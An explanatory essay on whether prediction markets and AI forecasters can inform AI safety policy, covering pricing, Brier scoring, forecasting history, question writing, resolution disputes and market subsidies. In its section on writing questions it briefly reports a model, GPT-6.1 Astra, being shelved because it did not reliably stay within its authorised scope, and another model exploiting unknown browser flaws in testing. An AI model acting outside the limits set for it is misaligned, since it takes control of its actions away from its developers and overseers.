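# Prediction markets and AI forecasters as sources of evidence for AI safety policy

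## Prediction markets, AI forecasters and how their forecasts are scored

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A contract is worth more when the event is more likely, so its price can serve as a probability. AI forecasters are newer. They are systems built on one or more language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, that research a question about the future and return a probability. Governments deciding how to respond to AI risks face many questions for which they have no probability, and advocates of both methods hope to provide one.

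One of these questions is whether the United States and China will sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what each side's data centres are doing. An official deciding whether to spend a year preparing for negotiations would want to know the odds. A prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi might list a contract on the treaty. A forecasting platform such as Metaculus, which combines probability forecasts from many people without any trading, might have the question open. The official could also ask an AI forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander did so in July 2026 and published the answers in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The system built by the startup FutureSearch gave the treaty a 1% chance, and the one built by another startup, Preseen, gave it 2.2%.

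Alexander's own movement has put money and effort into bringing about such a treaty. He admitted to an "uh oh" moment, then set the numbers aside because he thought the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. Whether he was justified depends on the forecasters' track record, which is hard to interpret without knowing where their probabilities come from and how people score them.

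### From a price to a probability

The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose the treaty contract sells for 20 cents and a trader believes the true chance is 30%. If she is right, she gains 80 cents three times in ten and loses her 20 cents seven times in ten. Her expected profit on each contract, in dollars, is

$$0.3 \times 0.80 \;-\; 0.7 \times 0.20 \;=\; 0.10$$

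which is half her stake, so she buys. Her buying pushes the price up. At 25 cents she still expects to make 5 cents on each contract; at 30 cents she expects nothing and stops. A trader who believes 10% does the opposite, and sells for 20 cents something he thinks is worth 10. The price comes to rest where nobody with money to spare expects to profit by moving it, and that is the sense in which a price of 20 cents is a forecast of 20%. It is a compromise among the traders in which each one's opinion counts for as much as he or she is willing to stake on it.

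In an earlier post, Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, Alexander claims that in ideal conditions prediction market prices are accurate and "canonical". If a market did consistently worse than a well-known expert, such as the election forecaster Nate Silver, anyone could get rich by betting on Silver's numbers. A contract that costs 30 cents when Silver puts the chance at 90% would triple the buyer's money on average. People would keep buying until the price reached 90 cents, and the market would no longer be worse than Silver. By canonical, Alexander means that a market produces a single public number that all sides of a dispute can accept, because anyone who thinks it is biased can make money by correcting it. If a Republican market gave the Democrats a 10% chance of winning an election and a Democratic market gave the Republicans 10%, a trader could buy both contracts for 20 cents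 and collect $1 whichever party won. These trades would soon pull the two markets' prices together.

The same pressure works against manipulation. Alexander tried to manipulate a market on the site Manifold by spending $200 in play money on a contract about whether Manifold's founder would face a felony charge. He raised the probability from 5% to 95%, and other traders moved it back within an hour. This is weak evidence because it was one trial on one question where everybody knew the right answer, but it does show traders correcting a manipulated price.

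Prediction markets depend on traders correcting wrong prices for profit, but often there is too little profit in doing so. Scott Alexander gives several examples in the Astral Codex Ten FAQ. Futuur, a small market, put the chance that humans would not reach Mars by 2024 at only 75%. This was plainly too low, but the market held about $100, so a trader would have had to tie up $100 for a year to make about $33. Prices on PredictIt, where regulators capped each person's bet at $850, leaned slightly conservative for years, and Alexander estimated that removing the lean would take something like $85,000. Fees and distrust also discourage traders. A 10% mispricing isn't worth correcting if there is a 15% chance that the site will fail or resolve the question wrongly.

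The wait for a payout also distorts prices, especially when probabilities are small. Alexander notes that a trader who can earn 5% a year in shares has no reason to correct a contract that is 4% off and pays out in a year. A trader certain that the treaty has a 1% chance within the year could bet against it by buying the opposite contract, which pays $1 if there is no treaty. If the site pays no interest on her money, she would have to buy that contract for about 94 cents or less to expect a return above 5%. The treaty contract could therefore trade at nearly 6 cents before she had a reason to bet against it, so a market price of 3 cents on such a question is compatible with every trader believing the chance is 1%.

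An AI forecaster needs no traders, but without trading there is also no pressure for different forecasts to converge on a single accepted number. FutureSearch's 1% and Preseen's 2.2% differ by more than a factor of two, and nobody profits by closing the gap unless a market lists the same question.

### Brier scores and calibration

The standard measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over *N* questions with forecasts *f* and outcomes *o*,

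$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

and lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it does not happen, the same forecasts score 0.81 and 0.36, so the bolder forecaster pays heavily for being wrong. Answering 0.5 to everything earns 0.25.

The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the true probability of an event is *p* and a forecaster states *q*. The score to expect is

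$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster who wants a good score does best by stating exactly what he or she believes, without exaggerating or hedging. Even a perfect forecaster can't reduce the first term, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance.

A Brier score means very little on its own, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Someone who forecasts only sunrises will score far better than someone who forecasts only close elections, whatever their skill. According to Astral Codex Ten, the only way to measure forecasting ability is to compare forecasters with each other, including some group whose ability readers already have a feel for. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives a typical comparison from the ForecastBench benchmark in October 2025.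 The language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, and superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. The gap of 0.02 is easier to interpret than either score. If the superforecasters had stated the true probabilities (they surely did not, but the assumption gives a sense of scale), a forecaster 0.02 behind them would be off by about 14 percentage points on a typical question.

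Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This can be checked by grouping past forecasts by stated probability and counting how many events in each group happened. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 50% is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't show which events are more likely, and his Brier score is 0.25. Another forecaster gives 90% to the five events that happen and 10% to the five that do not. She gets a better score of 0.01, although her calibration is slightly off because her 90% events happened every time.

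Small probabilities are also hard to check, because it takes a very long record to tell whether a forecaster's 1% means 1% or 2%. If a hundred events each have a 1% chance, one should happen on average, but none or two would not be surprising.

A market's price keeps changing, so scoring its forecasts also requires choosing when to take the price. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), an essay by the head of FutureSearch, takes prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled and measures both their Brier score and their calibration. The probability is usually taken to be the midpoint between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. A market will look more accurate a week before the event than three months before, so a claim about its accuracy should state how far ahead the price was taken.

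### From Hayek to the AI forecasters

The theory behind prediction markets goes back to *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), which argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among many people, and that much of it is knowledge of a particular time and place that no statistic captures. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a new use for it has appeared or a source of it has failed. Users of tin all over the world then economise on it, though hardly any of them know or need to know why the price rose. Hayek was writing about the prices of goods that people buy to use. A bet on an event has no use apart from the payout, so applying his argument to a market whose whole purpose is the information in its price took a further step.

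In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson (2000) quotes Hayek on scattered knowledge and proposes a form of government that he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would estimate which policies raise it. A proposal would become law when a market clearly estimates that it would increase expected welfare. The estimate comes from comparing two prices, one for welfare if the government adopts the policy and one for welfare if it does not. The market calls off the bets whose condition is not met.

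Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy* also lists evidence that markets do well against other institutions. Racetrack odds improve on racetrack experts, orange juice futures on government weather forecasts, and betting markets on election polls, and markets at Hewlett Packard beat the company's official forecasts of its printer sales. These are good results, but they involve events that recur often and are measured soon afterwards, so they are weaker evidence of how well markets would forecast the effects of an unprecedented treaty. Hanson also concedes that markets with high trading costs seem to show a long-shot bias, a tendency to misprice unlikely outcomes, and many of the outcomes that worry people about AI are unlikely.

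DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, made the first attempt to bring such a market into the US government's security work, proposing contracts on political events. Critics attacked the plan as "terrorism futures", and the agency dropped it (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004, *Prediction Markets*). An offshore exchange meanwhile opened a contract on whether Admiral John Poindexter, the official associated with the project, would lose his job. Academic opinion was more favourable. *Statement on Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Sunder and colleagues, 2007), whose signatories included Daniel Kahneman, Hanson and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, argued that these markets could substantially improve decisions in business and government, and asked US regulators to create a safe harbour for small-stakes markets.

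Tetlock's own work took a different route, without money at its centre. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in the early 2010s in which university teams competed to put the most accurate probabilities on world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. About 2,800 volunteers turned up, by the count in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Alexander's review of Tetlock's book on the project. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers picked out the top 2% of forecasters each year, named them "superforecasters" and put them on teams together for the following year. (The tournament used Brier's original formula, which adds up the error on "yes" and the error on "no" and so gives numbers twice as large as the ones above.)

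The team won by a wide margin every year. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, attribute this to finding talent, training people in probabilistic reasoning, having them work in teams, grouping the best forecasters together, and combining the forecasts with better algorithms. One technique the algorithms use is extremizing, which moves the average forecast away from 50%. If sixty people with partly different evidence all say 70%, their combined evidence supports a probability higher than 70%. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that these methods together beat the simple average of the crowd.

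It is harder to say how much of this success comes from the superforecasters' individual talent. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, across hundreds of questions, their performance did not slip back in either of the next two years, as one would expect if luck had helped put them in the top 2%. But by then they were also working in elite teams, which the project credits with part of its success, so the result does not isolate talent. Slate Star Codex also cautions that the organisers chose the 2% cut-off, and that there is no evidence of a natural gap between superforecasters and the people just below them.

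Markets with large sums at stake arrived about a decade later. Farsight reports that a US federal appeals court allowed Kalshi to list contracts on election outcomes in October 2024, and that year's presidential race drew heavy trading. By 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket were handling billions of dollars a month, though Asterisk finds that most of it went on sports and other subjects of little use to policymakers.

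FutureSearch says that it was the first to enter AI systems in a prediction market, a play-money one, in January 2024, and that they outperformed most of the human traders. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, made a much stronger claim in a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The post's main reservation is that the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and compares today's systems with them by statistical extrapolation. Hatch criticizes this comparison in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. He writes for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' work, so he has an interest in the answer. His complaint is still fair, because the humans and the machines have been answering completely different questions. The institute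 plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

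## Writing a question about AI risk that can be resolved

Nobody can pay out a contract or compute a Brier score until someone rules on whether the event happened. That ruling is the question's resolution, and the written rules and named sources it is based on are the resolution criteria. Traders and AI forecasters both estimate the probability of the event the criteria describe. If that event differs from the risk an official is worried about, she will be wrong to treat the probability as a forecast of that risk.

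This happens easily with AI risk because the main concepts are loosely defined. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere mentions a fellow forecaster who knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do). "Existential risk" can mean human extinction or the loss of most of what humanity might have achieved. A question writer can leave such terms vague and accept that forecasters will answer slightly different questions, or put a lot of work into defining them precisely. Sempere likes neither option, but thinks forecasting works best with clear definitions.

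### From a concern to a question

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The question "Will AI agents escape human control?" has no date, and two careful people could disagree about whether this has already happened. "Will an AI agent hack software without permission in 2027?" is better because it has a date and an event that somebody could observe.

Question writers can test a draft by applying it to real events. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's statement that its model GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine during testing. Google presumably hadn't given permission, so the incident might count under the draft, even though the model was apparently doing what its testers wanted rather than escaping their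 control.

Another event from the same month comes closer to the concern. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This suggests asking whether a company will hold back a model because it would not stay within its limits. The writer still has to settle which companies count, how long a delay matters and whose word to take for the reason. A full version might read:

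> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will a leading AI company cancel or withdraw the public release of a model, or delay it by at least 90 days, because the model acted outside limits the company had set for it? A company is leading if, in the previous two years, it trained a model with at least 1% of the computing power of the largest training run known at the time. The question resolves Yes if the company gives this reason in its own publications, or on the record to Reuters or the Associated Press, by 31 March 2028. Reports from unnamed sources are not enough. The model's conduct need not be the only reason the company gives. Conduct in internal tests counts, but harmful acts that a person asked for do not. Restricting some features of a model that the company releases does not count either. Three computer security researchers, named when the question opens, decide unclear cases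 by majority vote.

The definition of a leading company is adapted from one that Sempere's group used. He concedes that it requires good records of how much computing power each company has used, and that such records may not exist in future.

If the question had covered 2026, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would fit the description of the event, and the ruling would depend on whether OpenAI had confirmed the reason on the record. The two browser flaws would not count. OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra's most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users, which Business Standard also reports, would not count either. A writer who considers such a restriction a warning sign could delete the sentence about features, and forecasters should then give a higher probability.

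The question would also resolve No if a company saw a model ignore its limits and released it anyway, so a low probability could reflect careless companies as easily as safe models. For imprecise concepts, Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index, an approach he takes from a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A second question here could be how many outside organisations will confirm that an AI agent entered their systems without permission. A count stays informative even if such intrusions become so common that "at least one" is nearly certain. Sets of overlapping questions take more work to write, and Sempere adds that forecasters can find them dull.

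### Finding the questions that would change minds

The answer to a clear question can still be of little use to an official trying to judge the risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to address this problem between May 2022 and October 2023. The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interview lasted about an hour and began with the interviewee's probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. (The study defined this as a world population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.) The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially, usually tracing a path of increasingly strong warning signs through 2030, 2050 and 2070. A "conditional tree" is a diagram of these events,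 with the interviewee's revised probability of extinction along each branch.

A separate team turned the interviewees' rough ideas into 75 questions. The team drafted several versions of each question, looked for events that a version would wrongly count or miss, and considered how practical each version would be to resolve and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. They also adjusted thresholds so that the answer would not be obvious in advance.

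One worry was that AI systems might take away people's ability to run their own lives. The finished question, which resolves in 2030, lists several conditions, any of which is enough for a yes. One is that AI systems freeze assets for more than a year, affecting at least 1% of a country's population or 0.5% of its GDP. Another is that they keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The rest set similar thresholds for movement, internet access, housing and jobs.

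To decide which questions were worth asking, the researchers estimated each one's value of information. This depends on how far the answer would move a forecaster's probability of extinction, weighted by how likely each answer is. Let *p* be the current probability of extinction and *c* the chance that the warning sign appears. Let *p*₁ be the probability of extinction if it does appear and *p*₀ the probability if it does not. Then

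$$\text{VOI} = c\,D(p_1, p) + (1-c)\,D(p_0, p)$$

where

$$D(q,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. A question that settled the matter completely would score

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

and the study reports each question's value as a percentage of this maximum. The percentage can be read as the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

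One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the "disempowerment" event above at 0.5%. If the event happened, their estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10%. If it did not, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05%, because the average of the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must be 0.1%. The formula gives 0.0020 out of a possible 0.0079, or 25%, which matches the figure in the study. So a question about an unlikely event can be valuable if the event would change the forecaster's mind enough.

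McCaslin and colleagues used forecasts from eight superforecasters to compare their own questions with the most popular AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, theirs were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their set also had a larger share of questions about concrete harms from AI (20%, compared with 7% on the platforms) and a smaller share about how fast AI will advance.

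I think the general finding is plausible, but the ratios are much less reliable than they look. The eight raters all started with a low probability of extinction, and single answers dominate some of the averages. The disempowerment question scored 3.55% on average, but without the one superforecaster who gave it 25%, the average would be about 0.5%. The platform questions were also at a disadvantage because they weren't written as clues about extinction. Finally, the scores depend on how much people said they would change their minds. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction between the main survey and a later one, which makes me doubt one-off answers of this kind. When the first questions resolve in 2030, the researchers hope to check whether people update as they predicted.

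Even the best question for the superforecasters scored only 6.3%, so it removed little of their uncertainty. It asked whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people, followed by a response that experts judged ineffective. The experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, against the superforecasters' 0.25%. They learned most from a different question, which asked whether there would still be no AGI by 2070 that passes tests of alignment (roughly, of whether it does what its developers intend). That question scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters. An official who wants evidence that both groups will accept therefore has fewer good questions to choose from. One candidate is the disempowerment question, which ranked first in both groups among the questions resolving by 2030.

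The method is also labor-intensive. It took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and the quick screening survey meant to save effort was a poor predictor of the experts' later ratings. One question, on AI systems buying goods by themselves, ranked second with the experts for 2030, even though the researchers had picked it at random from the bottom half of the screening results. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future and perhaps using language models for some of the work.

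### When the criteria and the event come apart

Even carefully worded questions can lead to disputes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* collects examples from 2025 and early 2026, when prediction markets had grown so large that a technicality could cost traders a lot of money. In January 2026 the United States bombed Venezuela, captured President Maduro and announced that it would run the country. Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and its market on an invasion resolved No. The definition depended on intent, which outsiders can rarely observe. A question about whether an AI system "tried" to escape would have the same problem.

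If a question names a source for its resolution, that source has to be accurate and up to date. One contract, on when a US government shutdown would end, relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* recounts that President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November but the office updated its site on the 13th, so traders who had the date right lost. For a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, Polymarket's rules relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the resolution, the institute's map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket resolved the market Yes, and the advance was then removed from the map. The institute said the edit was unapproved and, Astral Codex Ten reports, fired a member of staff. Requiring two independent sources would have made it harder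 for a false edit to decide the market.

Errors of this kind matter most for unlikely events. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a wrong No if it happens and a 2% chance of a wrong Yes if it does not. Traders who know this should price the contract at

$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02 \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 cents, and about two-thirds of that price comes from the chance of a mistaken ruling. An official who took it for a 3% chance of catastrophe would be overestimating the risk threefold.

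The more common problem with AI questions is that the criteria are easy to apply but measure the wrong thing. Kalshi runs a market on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026. On 14 August it had drawn over $8.7 million in trades and gave Anthropic's Claude a 66% chance, according to the Brazilian sports paper Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026*. The market resolves by the ranking on LM Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI system, giving more credit for beating strong opponents. The ranking is clear, public and hard to fake, but "best" here means most popular with the people who vote on the site, and the contract pays the same however large the winner's lead. The 66% should therefore not be read as the chance that Anthropic will have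 the most dangerous model, or even the most capable one.

Resolution criteria can also go out of date. Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. A single system must pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest that no longer runs. It must also do well on a language puzzle and on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and learn to explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The rules allow fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data, but a company that trains on much of the internet has no reason to follow that limit. Forecasters who notice such obstacles may move their dates later even if they think AI is advancing faster than they expected, which may be why the question's median date has moved later while capabilities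 rose. Metaculus's more demanding question on "general AI" requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a model car, so the forecast date also depends on progress in robotics.

Markets on whether a company will announce AGI don't have to define AGI, but they forecast the announcement rather than AGI itself. Kalshi's rules for one such market, as copied on the crypto wallet Solflare's page *When will any company achieve AGI?*, require a company to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI. "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count. OpenAI came close to making such a statement when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people may look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, he also welcomed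 his audience to the AGI era and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But the company's launch materials made no formal claim, as Business Standard notes. A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive announced on X that Astra had achieved AGI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

None of this looks like enough for a Yes under the letter of Kalshi's rules, because Brockman was giving a personal view and Huang was describing another company's model. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces the much shorter rule for a separate market on OpenAI alone, which requires only that OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", with OpenAI as the source. It is harder to say whether a president speaking "personally" at his company's own briefing meets that rule.

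Incentives can also make an announcement more or less likely when the technology hasn't changed. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were once due to end when OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. The two companies removed that link in April 2026. Traders in the OpenAI market had good reason to follow the contract negotiations, which made the market price much less useful to an official who wanted to know about AI capabilities.

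### Who makes the ruling

Kalshi's staff rule on how its markets resolve. This is quick, and traders know who is responsible, but the outcome depends heavily on how one company reads its own rules. Kalshi's market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars was to resolve when a major news source published viewing figures. The New York Times published a preliminary number within minutes, without saying that it was preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept to the first number, which followed the text of the rule but rewarded traders who had bet on a figure that turned out to be wrong.

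Polymarket uses a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters put up their own coins, and the losing side forfeits coins to the winning side, so each voter tries to vote with the majority. The hope is that voters will coordinate on the truth because it is the obvious answer. Holders also have a reason to want honest rulings, since UMA loses value if nobody trusts the votes. The system struggles when there is no obvious answer, as when traders bet on whether President Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit. Astral Codex Ten puts the stakes at over $100 million and a16z crypto at over $200 million. Some news outlets called his jacket a suit, but the final ruling was No. Large UMA holders can also vote on markets they have bet on, which a16z crypto considers a serious conflict of interest even if they vote fairly.

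Astral Codex Ten counts only one of its disputed cases as a real breakdown of the voting. In March 2025, traders who had bet on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine pushed for a Yes ruling while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended No two minutes before the vote closed, too late to change the result. Polymarket then switched its recommendation to Yes, and the final vote was 99% in favour. Voters nearly always follow the company's recommendation, so the system is less decentralised than it sounds.

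Alexander warns against judging the platforms by such stories, since Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand. He is right that the error rate matters more than the worst case, but we can't calculate that rate from a list of famous disputes. An overall rate would also understate the error rate for questions about AI risk, because sports make up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and people seldom dispute who won a match.

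Expert panels can rule on matters that no website or statistic records. Several questions in the conditional trees study depend on them, including one on whether extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at fairly low cost. Panels cost money, and someone has to keep them running until the question resolves. The choice of members matters too. The experts in that study thought extinction from AI about 67 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so panels drawn from the two groups might well judge the same evidence differently. In finance, committees of large market participants have long voted on whether a company or country has defaulted on its debt, which decides who gets paid on credit default swaps. According to a16z crypto, critics have accused these committees of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions.

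The newest proposal is to have an AI judge resolve the market. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who advises technology companies, argues for this in the a16z crypto piece, whose publisher is a venture capital firm with an interest in crypto. The creator of a market would choose a particular version of a language model and write its exact instructions, and a blockchain would record both before trading starts. Traders could inspect the judge in advance, and nobody could bribe it. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for predictable ones. He also accepts that people could plant false stories in the model's sources, so the Myrnohrad map could have misled an AI judge. He recommends starting with low-stakes contracts to build up a record.

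AI judges have further problems with questions about AI risk. Hall's argument that the judge has no stake in the outcome is weaker if the company under suspicion developed the judge. A model fixed in 2026 would also have to remain available until the question resolves, perhaps in 2030 or later, and interpret events that nobody had in mind when they wrote its instructions. An AI judge also doesn't help when the facts never become public. If a company discovers that a model has acted outside its limits and tells nobody, the staff member, the token holders, the panel and the AI would all have to rule No.

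## Getting a forecast from a prediction market

An official with a well-written question can check whether Kalshi or Polymarket already lists it and read the price. If neither does, she can sponsor a new market. Either way, she needs to know the market's liquidity, which is how much people can trade without moving the price much. Volume, the total traded since the market opened, doesn't measure this, because a market can have a volume of $1 million and hardly anyone willing to trade today.

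### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, which are lists of standing offers. One trader will buy up to 500 contracts at 18 cents, another will sell up to 300 at 22 cents, and a trade takes place when somebody accepts an offer. The midpoint of 20 cents is a reasonable estimate of the probability. But the midpoint is also 20 cents when the best offers are 5 and 35 cents, and the official learns very little from it then. She should look at the gap between the best offers and the number of contracts on each side. In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, Sempere describes a deep market on J. D. Vance winning in 2028, with $5 million in volume and almost $500,000 in bets between 20% and 30%.

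Obscure questions rarely attract much trading. A trader who has studied such a question can't profit unless somebody takes the other side of the trade, and people hesitate to post offers because whoever accepts them may know more than they do.

An automated market maker avoids this problem because it is a program that always offers to trade. It quotes a price for any number of contracts and raises the price as people buy. Manifold, where people bet play money, uses one. Traders whose estimates are more accurate than the program's prices will take money from it, so somebody has to fund it.

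The best-known design comes from Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), though Manifold uses a different formula. Hanson starts from a scoring rule, a formula like the Brier score that rewards one person for an honest forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast if they pay the previous forecaster's reward, and they collect a reward for their own forecast. The sponsor is paying for one person's forecast if only one person takes part, but the rule works as a market maker when many do. The sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, so it doesn't rise with the number of traders.

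Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out the version based on logarithms. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome *i* that traders have bought so far. The program computes

$$C = b\,\ln\sum_i e^{q_i/b}$$

and charges each trader the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. With two outcomes, the price of a Yes contract is

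$$p = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}+e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}}$$

The sponsor chooses *b*. The larger it is, the less the price moves for each contract bought.

Before anyone trades, both quantities are zero, so the price is 50 cents and *C* equals *b* ln 2. Suppose the event then becomes certain, and traders buy a huge number *Q* of Yes contracts. *C* is now almost exactly *Q*, so the traders have paid *Q* − *b* ln 2 and will receive *Q*. The sponsor loses *b* ln 2, about 0.69*b*, and no pattern of trading can make the loss larger.

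### What a subsidy buys

A sponsor who is willing to lose $10,000 can therefore set *b* at about 14,400. Raising the price from *p* to *p′* costs a trader *b* ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p′*)], so the cost in dollars of moving it from 10% to 20% is

$$14{,}400 \times \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} \;\approx\; 1{,}700$$

The trader gets about 11,700 contracts for this, and gains $10,000 if the event happens. If the true chance is 20%, her expected profit is about $640. This rewards her for discovering that the market was wrong by a factor of two, and might pay for a day or two of research. With a subsidy of $1 million, the amounts are a hundred times larger. The same move costs about $170,000, and discovering the error earns $64,000 on average, which would pay for a serious investigation.

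Sempere's "stylized ambitious project" is to put 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket with $1 million of liquidity each. Under Hanson's rule, the total loss could not exceed $100 million, but the sponsor should expect to lose most of it. The outcome is usually public before a market closes, and traders then push the price to nearly 0 or 100%, which costs the sponsor nearly the maximum of *b* ln 2 either way. Some of the money goes to people who were merely quick to read the news. The sponsor could lose less by stopping trading earlier. If the price was 20% when trading stopped and the event never happened, the loss would be 68% of the maximum. On an order book like Polymarket's, the sponsor would instead have to pay traders to keep large offers standing, and the cost would depend on the terms they agreed.

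Sempere thinks the project would be worth doing if funding were abundant, because pundits who dismiss AI progress and enthusiasts who exaggerate it would both have to take a market price into account. But he doubts it is the best use of $100 million, and thinks several forecasting organisations could do a good job for less. He runs one himself, Sentinel, though he doesn't claim it would be the most efficient choice.

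Sponsors can also cut their expected costs by opening the market at their own best estimate, as Hanson points out. With *b* at 14,400, a market opened at 10% has an expected cost of at most about $4,700 if that estimate is right. The sponsor still has to be able to bear a loss of up to $33,000 if the event happens.

Subsidies work badly for events with very low probabilities, such as many of the AI catastrophes an official might ask about. In the market with the $10,000 subsidy, a trader can raise the price from 1% to 2% with $146. Another trader who wants to push it back to 1% has to put up $10,000 to make at most $146, so the price could easily stay too high, as with the treaty contract. Markets can't forecast extinction at all, as a commenter on Sempere's post objected, because nobody would be alive to collect on a Yes contract.

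### What people bet on

A sponsor would be unnecessary if the big platforms already had markets on the right questions. For his Asterisk essay, Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, examined about 194,000 markets, including everything on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026. He removed sports, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment, weather and other categories he considered never useful, which left 13,500. He then used FutureSearch's tools to sort these by how they might help somebody, for instance by tracking a risk or showing whether a policy will take effect. He found 6,797 that could be useful if they were accurate and reached the right people.

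AI accounts for a very small share of this trading. Schwarz found dozens of markets, with about $25 million in volume, where traders bet on which companies would have the top AI models on certain dates. Traders had put $238 million on whether Judy Shelton would be nominated as chair of the Federal Reserve. Schwarz thought the AI markets weren't good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. Some last only a week, and Kalshi settles its weekly ones by the Arena popularity ranking.

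When Astral Codex Ten surveyed Polymarket's technology section in January 2026, the markets on which company would have the best AI extended only to mid-year, and the June market did not offer Google as an answer. Other contracts covered whether Anthropic would still lead in coding in late March (44%), whether Anthropic or OpenAI would go public that year, and what xAI would call its next model. In August, Lance! reported $8.7 million for Kalshi's market on the best AI at the end of 2026, a large sum by the standards of these markets. Kalshi's contracts on AGI announcements are more relevant to AI safety, but they have the drawbacks already described.

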